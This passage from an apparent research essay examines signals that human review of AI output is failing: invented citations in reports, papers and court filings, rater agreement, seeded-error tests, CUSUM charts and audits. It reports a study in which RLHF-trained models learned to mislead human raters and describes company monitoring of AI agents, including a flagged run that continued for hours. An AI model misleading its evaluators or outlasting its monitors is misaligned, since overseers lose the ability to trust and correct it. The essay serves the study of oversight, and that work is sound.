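Deloitte produced the new version after what it called a comprehensive independent review, directed by its own chief risk officer. DEWR replaced that version too, on 3 February 2026, "to address identified corrections", according to a notice on the page for its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). DEWR did not explain in the notice what was wrong or whether AI had caused it. This last known correction came seven months after the original report, and after a review meant to find the errors.

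Deloitte maintained that none of the changes affected its findings or recommendations. If so, the practical harm was limited to the refund, damage to the firm's reputation and the time spent on corrections. The department believed the errors could undermine the substance of the analysis as well as its credibility, because a reader who cannot trace a claim to its source has less reason to accept it.

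In June 2026, Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI*, reported that another large consultancy had published a report full of AI hallucinations (invented content presented as fact). The same month, Masnick (2026) described lawyers who had filed a brief citing fake cases and then submitted a corrected brief with more of them.

### Invented citations in accepted papers

Research papers provide better data than single scandals because anyone can check thousands of them for the same fault. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language technology. The researchers used software to find references with no match in the main databases, then searched for each one by hand. They found at least one invented citation in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28 percent) and 275 from 2025 (2.59 percent). At EMNLP, the last of the 2025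 conferences, the share was 3.7 percent.

These are minimum figures, because the researchers checked only references that appeared to come from a few common sources. About two thirds of the affected papers had one or two suspicious references among roughly 40. Sakai and colleagues think a reviewer would notice such a reference only if it fell within the reviewer's specialty.

GPTZero, a company that sells detection software, listed 100 invented citations in 51 of 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest AI conferences. At least three reviewers had evaluated each paper. The company has a commercial interest in finding such errors, but readers can look up each citation. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) checked the final versions of papers accepted for its 2026 conference before publishing them. It reports that over 100 of these papers cited literature that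 does not exist, even though reviewers had already identified many other submissions with the same fault.

A survey in *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that reviewers miss invented citations mostly because they do not look for them, not because they are unable to find them. The survey received 94 valid responses from researchers. Of those who had reviewed papers, 76.7 percent did not check references thoroughly. Among authors, 41.5 percent admitted copying reference entries without checking them. Invented citations are therefore good evidence of limited time and attention, but weak evidence of whether reviewers can still judge the science.

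Xu and colleagues also show why an error count needs a baseline. They checked 2.2 million references from 56,381 papers on AI and computer security and found invalid ones in 1.61 percent of the 2025 papers, compared with an average of 0.89 percent for 2020 to 2024. People made citation errors before chatbots existed, so only part of the 2025 figure can be due to AI.

### Invented citations in court filings

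Courts are more likely than conferences to discover an invented source, because the opposing side has a reason to look up every case. Since April 2025 the researcher Damien Charlotin has maintained a database of court decisions about material invented by AI. It contained 2,334 decisions on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

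*AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material, plus some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It excludes fake citations that no court has discussed. Of the 1,492 American entries that Vaquill (2026) counted in October, most (885) concerned people representing themselves, and 587 involved a lawyer.

British counts depend heavily on the definition used. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had collected 100 entries by October 2026, including suspected and disputed ones. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism separately searched published judgments for any problem with AI tools and found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one case, a police officer had asked Microsoft's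 Copilot to write a tear-jerking statement on behalf of a victim's family.

The trend is less clear than the total. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a US appeals court, cited the database as evidence of a growing problem that "shows no sign of abating". But the quarterly figures that Robert reports for 2026 fell from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The first 54 days of the fourth quarter had 117 cases, a pace that would bring the quarter's total to about 200. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools.

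Part of the fall may be due to delays in adding cases to the database. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 of the 2,334 cases for earlier years. But Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave a total of only 712 at the end of December 2025. If the quarters refer to the dates of the decisions, as these totals suggest, about a quarter of the older cases were added after the year they were decided. Similar late additions could erase the 19 percent drop from the first quarter to the third. The fourth quarter's drop is larger and would be harder to explain this way.

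A real decline would still not show that lawyers have become better at checking. If models invent fewer cases, fewer fakes will reach the courts even if nobody checks for them. Other errors could increase without producing any court decisions. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that AI's legal mistakes include arguments that quietly hurt the client, and a judge has no reason to write about an argument that was merely weaker than it should have been.

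### Correcting for use and attention

The simplest correction is to divide errors by the number of uses. Hicks cites a survey in which 96 percent of summer associates, the law students who work at firms between academic years, used AI at work in 2026, up from 80 percent a year earlier. If each user made as many undetected errors as before, the total would rise by a fifth.

The rate of AI errors in court filings is unknown because nobody knows how many filings used AI. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) compares about 955 documented American cases with roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023, or one in 42,000. Most of those 40 million probably involved no AI research, so the rate per AI-assisted filing must be higher. In tests of specialist legal research tools, 17 to 33 percent of answers contained hallucinations, according to a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's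 *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The gap between the two figures includes errors that lawyers caught before filing and errors that nobody has noticed since. The counts don't separate these two groups, so they don't show how often checking works or fails.

Attention is harder to correct for. Charlotin finds cases through referrals as well as searches, and the four or five interviews a week Charlotin at first gave about the database must have brought in more referrals. Coverage of the United States is strongest partly because its court records are easier to get. A team that tracks its own errors can reduce this problem by recording how each one was found. If user complaints double after a news story while the number of errors found in routine checks stays level, the story is a more likely cause than a rise in errors.

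One measure of errors in AI-written code is the share of changes that a team later reverses. At the company that He and colleagues studied, this share did not rise as human review became less common. That is mildly reassuring, because the measure already accounts for the growing volume of code. However, a team reverses a change only when someone notices a problem and traces it to that change. A security flaw can go unnoticed for years, and programmers often fix a bug with a new change instead of reversing the old one.

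### Sorting errors by when they were made

A developer can remove much of the delay by grouping errors by when the faulty output was released. In the first example, outputs from the last month before the error rate doubled yield 26 known errors within six months, and outputs from the first month afterwards yield 53. The doubling is clear after six months, when the total number of discoveries has risen by only a quarter. After one month, the counts are 5 and 10, a difference that could easily be chance.

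Error counts for different months are comparable only if each month's outputs have been in use for the same length of time. If the company lists all known errors by month of release at the end of month 6, it will see 53 for month 1 but only 10 for month 6, because most of the errors in month 6's outputs have not been found yet. The newest outputs will always look best in such a list. Counts of reversed code changes have the same problem unless the team tracks each change for the same number of weeks.

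This correction is easy for citations because papers are dated. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large archives and sorted them by the citing paper's date. The share of references with no matching title was fairly stable until late 2022. The researchers treated that level as the normal rate of typing errors and database gaps, and counted only the excess as invented. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.21 to 0.39 percent of references in three of the archives, and 1.91 percent in SSRN, which covers social science and law. They estimate that the four archives together received 146,932 invented citations in 2025.

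The steepest growth began in mid-2024, about a year and a half before the NeurIPS and EMNLP findings appeared. Zhao and colleagues also found higher rates in fields where abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44), which supports the view that AI caused most of the increase.

### Audits of released work

All of these corrections rely on errors that someone happened to find. An audit instead thoroughly checks each output in a random sample of those released, so it can find errors that no user would have reported. It also measures the current error rate directly, without waiting for a backlog to build up.

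Random audits take a lot of time when errors are rare. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 1 to 2 percent, auditors need to check about 2,300 outputs before the change and as many after it, by the formula given earlier for seeded errors. At half an hour per output, each sample takes more than 1,100 hours. Software can reduce the work when it can discard most of the sound material. Xu and colleagues' program narrowed 2.2 million references to 2,530 suspicious ones, which still took 16 people about a month to check.

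Counting the same kind of fault before and after a review shows how well the review catches it. Zhao and colleagues compared manuscripts that the preprint archive arXiv had rejected with those it had accepted. They estimate that 78.8 percent of the invented citations in submissions got past its moderators. This is a false approval rate for errors that occurred naturally rather than being planted, although the moderators' job does not include checking reference lists.

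The published journal versions of 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references still contained 85.3 percent of the invented citations. This figure probably overstates how often journals miss false references, because it covers only published papers and leaves out any rejections for false references.

Audits can also be badly wrong. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0 percent of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced to any source. A reader's question about the figures led him to repeat the work, and he withdrew the result that November in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026). The original program had read references from PDF files, in which lost spaces and stray text had broken valid identifiers, and it had extracted no citations from 16 of the papers. When he used the papers' source files and checked doubtful cases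 by hand, he found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14 percent.

The first audit had both flagged valid citations and missed fabricated ones. None of the 939 citations it had flagged as untraceable was fabricated, and nine of the 13 real fabrications were in papers it had failed to read. Some were hard to recognize because they combined a real paper's identifier with invented authors and an altered title. İlter gives a confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.25 percent, but the true uncertainty is wider because 11 of the 13 fabrications came from two papers.

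Zhao and colleagues' method is less vulnerable to this kind of mistake. If a program wrongly fails to match the same share of references every year, subtracting the earlier rate removes the error. The subtraction would fail if references had become harder to match for some other reason, such as a new file format, but this is unlikely to have happened at about the same time in four archives that were built differently.

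Auditors have the same limits as other evaluators. They need only a database to check whether a source exists, but they have to understand both the source and the claim to judge whether one supports the other. Zhao and colleagues consider real citations that don't support the claim a more common problem than nonexistent sources. Finding the faulty answers in Humanity's Last Exam also took expert knowledge.

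### What late evidence can test

Later evidence shows that harm occurred, and sometimes how much. Vaquill found fines or other payments above $1 in 158 of the American cases involving lawyers. The median was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000. These court-ordered payments measure only part of the harm, because they leave out the hours judges and opponents spent looking for cases that did not exist.

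Evidence found after deployment can also show whether an earlier warning was worth heeding. For example, manual checks found an invented citation in 5 percent of papers in which Sakai and colleagues' automatic search had flagged one reference, and in 77 percent of those in which it had flagged four or more. An editor with little time therefore has a reason to start with papers that have four or more flags and to treat a single flag as weak evidence.

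The same method can show that a familiar sign of quality, such as a journal's prestige, is a weak indicator of how carefully references were checked. Zhao and colleagues divided biomedical journals into ten groups by scientific impact. The top group had fewer invented citations and the bottom group had more, but the eight groups between them showed no consistent trend.

Checking whether testers' doubts predict failures requires data on both successful and failed releases. The GPT-4o episode alone does not show that OpenAI should always listen to uneasy testers. The company had released five major updates to the model in about a year, and it has not published how often testers had doubts about the others. If they felt uneasy about every update, their unease could not have helped OpenAI choose which one to stop. A developer can find out whether warnings are useful by recording each one at the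 time of release, then auditing the models that drew warnings and those that did not with equal care.

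## The order in which the signals appear

A warning is most useful while raters can still see most faults, because the team can then find better evaluators before it releases many errors. The scenario below uses invented numbers to compare how early each signal changes.

### Five versions of one model

A developer releases five versions of a model. In every version, 40 percent of outputs are faulty, but with each release more of the faulty outputs look sound to crowd raters. As in the earlier example of a model with hidden faults, the crowd raters flag 80 percent of outputs that look faulty to them and 10 percent of those that look sound. The experts can still recognize every kind of fault, so they flag 80 percent of the outputs that are faulty and 10 percent of those that are sound.

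| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs that look sound to the crowd | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 87.5% |
| Crowd's detection rate | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Kappa between two crowd raters | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Crowd's approval rate | 62% | 69% | 76% | 83% | 87% |
| Approval gap to experts (points) | 0 | 7 | 14 | 21 | 25 |
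| Faulty share of approved outputs | 13% | 22% | 29% | 35% | 38% |

Approval rises with every version, which looks like steady progress. Meanwhile the share of approved outputs that are faulty almost triples.

Kappa falls later than the detection rate. By version 3, it has completed less than a quarter of its total fall, while the detection rate has completed more than half. Kappa depends on how evenly the outputs divide into those that look faulty and those that look sound, and it changes little until one group becomes rare. The starting error rate also matters. If the model were wrong 70 percent of the time, kappa would at first rise from 0.43 to 0.49 as a quarter of the faults became invisible.

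The closest experimental evidence comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, where approval and false approvals both rose while correctness barely changed. The experiment compared only two versions of each model, so it cannot show which signal changes first. Asking raters how sure they were would not have revealed the problem, because after RLHF they were more often confident in their wrong approvals. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a similar result, in which 36 people supervising a coding agent felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible error.

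A signal also has to change enough to stand out from chance. The next table uses the earlier sample-size reasoning for seeded errors to give the approximate number of items a team would need from each of version 1 and the later version to have an 80 percent chance of noticing the change.

| Signal | What the team counts | Version 1 to 2 | Version 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Outputs known to be faulty | 100 | 26 |
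| Approval rate | Outputs | 720 | 170 |
| Gap to experts | Outputs that both groups judge | 820 | 210 |
| Kappa | Outputs that two raters judge | 40,000 | 3,100 |

The detection rate gives by far the earliest warning, if the team has outputs it knows to be faulty. The expert gap needs about eight times as many items, and each one takes an expert's time. Approval is as sensitive as the expert gap, but it moves in the direction developers hope for. Kappa cannot realistically detect the first step.

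These figures translate into earlier warning only if the team tests every version. Errors that users discover are the last signal to appear in any case. In the earlier example, discoveries took 14 months to rise by half after the error rate doubled. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly notes that oversight by overloaded reviewers can stop working long before any particular failure gets past them.

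### When the assumptions fail

The scenario assumes that the seeded errors resemble the model's own and that the experts see every fault. The table below drops these assumptions one at a time, at the point where the crowd approves 76 percent of outputs. In the last column, the model has really improved. It is wrong 20 percent of the time, and all of its faults are visible. The last row assumes that auditors find every fault.

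| | Version 3 as above | Seeded errors too easy | Experts fooled too | Model really improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 76% | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| Kappa | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Detection rate on seeded errors | 45% | 80% | 45% | 80% |
| Approval gap to experts (points) | 14 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Faults found by auditing approved outputs | 29% | 29% | 29% | 5% |

*Easy seeded errors.* Airport baggage screeners search X-ray images into which software sometimes projects a picture of a weapon. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners at a European airport rate 600 such images. After correcting for how they had chosen the images, they estimated that 34 percent had a visible artifact or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners at the airport caught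 88 percent of the projected threats, but they may have caught some of them by recognizing that they were fake.

Data-labelling teams face a similar risk when they reuse a small set of test questions. According to *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021), workers can learn to recognize and flag the repeated questions.

Seeding can also make people better at finding only the seeded kind of error. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students searching for rare letters found more of them when given extra trials that always contained a target. When there were two possible targets, the benefit for each depended on how often it had appeared in the extra trials. A later experiment suggested that the extra trials worked by making targets seem more common, rather than through feedback. A seeded test could therefore have this effect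 on raters even if they never see their results.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, turns the comparison of seeded errors with the model's own, described earlier, into a ratio:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{miss rate on the model's own flaws}}{\text{miss rate on seeded flaws}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that seeded errors and the model's own flaws are equally hard to find. If the seeded errors in the scenario never change, the ratio is 1 for version 1, 1.9 for version 2 and 2.75 for version 3. The team needs an answer key or a thorough audit to identify the model's own flaws, because counting only the flaws that reviewers found would make the miss rate zero. Ghanem reports no measurements of the ratio.

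If the same faults fool both the crowd and the experts, the gap stays at zero through all five versions. The gap is harder to interpret if only some of those faults fool the experts. A gap of 7 points could mean that a quarter of the faults look sound to the crowd and none do to the experts, or that half look sound to the crowd and a quarter to the experts.

If the model really is improving, the fall in kappa is a false alarm. The seeded test could also give a false alarm if raters become less alert as faults become rarer.

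If the seeded errors are easy and the experts are also fooled, every signal except the audit looks the same as it would for a real improvement. A developer who wants to report progress should therefore audit some approved outputs even when the other signals look good.

### A cumulative-sum chart

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart can reveal both sudden declines and the slow ones that month-to-month comparisons overlook. It adds up small departures from a target until they amount to a warning. Page introduced the method in 1954, according to *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025). In its usual form,

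$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - \mu_0 - k), \qquad S_0 = 0.$$

For a seeded test, $x_i$ is 1 if the rater misses fault $i$ and 0 otherwise. The expected miss rate is $\mu_0$, and the allowance $k$ makes the chart ignore small departures from it. The chart raises an alarm when $S_i$ reaches a threshold $h$.

With an expected miss rate of 0.2 and an allowance of 0.05, each miss adds 0.75 and each catch subtracts 0.25, but the total never goes below zero. This run has a threshold of 4:

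| Seeded fault | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed? | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| $S_i$ | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2 | 1.75 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 3 | 3.75 | 3.5 | 4.25 |

The chart raises an alarm at the twelfth fault, after seven misses.

A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real drop. If raters keep catching 80 percent of faults and err independently, a threshold of 4 produces a false alarm about once every 276 seeded faults on average. If their detection rate drops to version 2's 62.5 percent, the alarm comes after about 28 faults. Raising the threshold to 5 doubles the average gap between false alarms to about 555 faults and lengthens the delay only to 36. At that threshold, a team that seeds 20 faults a week would have a false alarm about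 twice a year and would notice the drop in about two weeks.

The same formula works for numerical measures such as average review time. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives common settings of half a standard deviation for the allowance and four standard deviations for the threshold, with a second chart for movements in the opposite direction. Review time needs both charts because a change in either direction could signal trouble.

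A CUSUM chart doesn't let its total fall below zero, which keeps a good record from hiding a later decline. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, compared two charts of surgical deaths in 10,000 simulations. In one test, patients died at the expected rate of 10 percent, except for six deaths in a row just before the hundredth patient. At patient 100, the CUSUM chart was over its limit in every run, while a chart that carried forward credit from earlier survivals was over its limit in only 32 percent.

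Steiner and Woodall also adjust each score for the patient's risk, and a tester can do the same for seeded errors of different difficulty. If $p$ is the usual chance of missing a particular fault, and $R$ is the factor by which the odds of a miss would have to rise to cause concern, the scores are

$$\text{miss: } \ln\frac{R}{1-p+Rp}, \qquad \text{catch: } \ln\frac{1}{1-p+Rp}.$$

With $R=2$, the chart rises by 0.64 when a rater misses a contradiction that raters overlook 5 percent of the time, but by only 0.22 when a rater misses an omission that they overlook 60 percent of the time. Because of this weighting, the tester can change the mix of errors without causing a false alarm, if the difficulty estimates are right.

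### Monitoring in practice

Test scoring and data labelling have used parts of this approach for years. According to NCIEA's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring*, scoring organizations mix answers that experts have already scored into a rater's work, then retrain or dismiss raters who disagree with the experts too often. *GENIE* (2021), a system for evaluating machine-written text, uses test questions to estimate each crowd worker's accuracy as the answers arrive and looks for workers below 90 percent. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) uses similar questions to set annotators' pay.

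These systems are designed mainly to find individual bad raters. When a new model's errors become harder to see, every rater's detection rate falls at once, and a team that replaces the lowest scorers will hire people with the same limits. The team should also chart the detection rate of the whole panel.

To find out whether the raters or the new outputs caused an alarm, the team can have raters rejudge some of an old model's outputs, as it can when agreement falls. Exam scorers do the same with answers from an earlier sitting. Donoghue and Sgammato call this trend scoring in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*.

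Evidence conflicts on how often raters themselves change. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016), crowd workers who did at least 100 question-answering tasks averaged 88.4 percent accuracy at the start and 87.5 percent at the end. But the study counted an answer as accurate if a majority of other workers accepted it, so it could not have detected a decline shared by all the workers. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising AI gradually weakens the skills needed to supervise it. Their position paper draws on automation research from several fields and reports no new experiment, but the possibility is a good reason to keep re-testing raters on old outputs.

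In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) propose a CUSUM chart of how often clinicians disagree with an AI judge. They point out that disagreement can rise because the judge, the system it grades or the mix of patients has changed. They also recommend reviewing a random sample of the cases on which clinicians and the judge agree, because low disagreement can hide missed faults.

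AI developers have published little about how well their own reviewers perform. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week and that people review about 50 of them. Companies have tested such monitors with seeded flaws, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag. They propose that companies report the share of seeded flaws that get past both monitors and people.

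They also propose reporting how long people take to deal with a flagged problem. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A sudden increase in this time could be a sign that reviewers are overloaded, but the measure would miss problems that the monitors failed to flag.

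### The signals compared

In this table, D marks an entry supported by at least one measurement, sometimes from a related field such as baggage screening. R marks an entry based on reasoning or on invented numbers like those in the scenario. The costs are rough judgments.

| Signal | What it needs | Cost | Likely lead time | Main false alarm | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Existing verdicts | Very low | None; it rises as evaluation fails (D) | Stricter raters or harder tasks lower it (R) | Hidden errors look like progress (D) |
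| Agreement between raters | A second rater | Low | Short; kappa moves late (R) | Faults become rarer (D) | Biases that raters share (D) |
| Self-agreement | Hidden repeats | Low | Long if raters start guessing, otherwise none (R) | Ambiguous items (D) | A rater who makes the same mistake each time (R) |
| Second look at verdicts | More time, sources and reasons | Medium | Medium (R) | Reviewers add marks to seem useful (R) | Errors that reviewers cannot recognize (R) |
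| Gap between crowd and experts | Both groups judging the same outputs | High | Long while experts still see the faults (R) | Differences in taste or instructions (R) | Errors that experts also miss (D) |
| Comparison with professional work | New human work and expert raters | High | Short; critics answered one parity claim after five months (D) | The machine really has caught up (R) | Errors that raters miss without context (D) |
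| Detection of seeded errors | Realistic planted errors | Medium | Long (R) | Rarer faults make raters less alert (D) | Kinds of error that nobody planted (D) |
| Detection of the model's own errors | Tasks with hidden answer keys | Medium | Long; false approvals rose while correctness stayed flat (D) | Mistakes in the key (D) | Tasks that have no key (R) |
| Disputes the model wins | An answer key and blind adjudicators | High | Short; it moves as the model nears the key's accuracy (R) | Adjudicators believe a wrong argument (R) | Errors that the model and the key share (D) |
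| Gain from expert editing | Experts and blind scoring | High | Medium (R) | Little is left to improve (R) | Errors that editors and scorers both miss (R) |
| Review time | Software logs | Very low | Unpredictable (D) | Better tools or easier work (D) | Raters use all their time and still miss faults (D) |
| Perceived minus measured benefit | A controlled trial | High | Short; people must use the tool first (R) | Participants hold back the tasks where AI helps most (D) | Effects that nobody measures (R) |
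| Ratings after the outcome | Outcomes that users can see | Medium | None for the first users (R) | Bad luck (R) | Harm that users do not recognize (D) |
| Errors found in use | Reports from users and others | Low | None; discovery can take months (D) | Publicity or wider use (R) | Errors that nobody notices or reports (D) |
| Random audit of released work | Time, sources and expertise | High | None for work already released, but ahead of user reports (R) | Faulty checking software (D) | Errors that auditors cannot recognize (R) |
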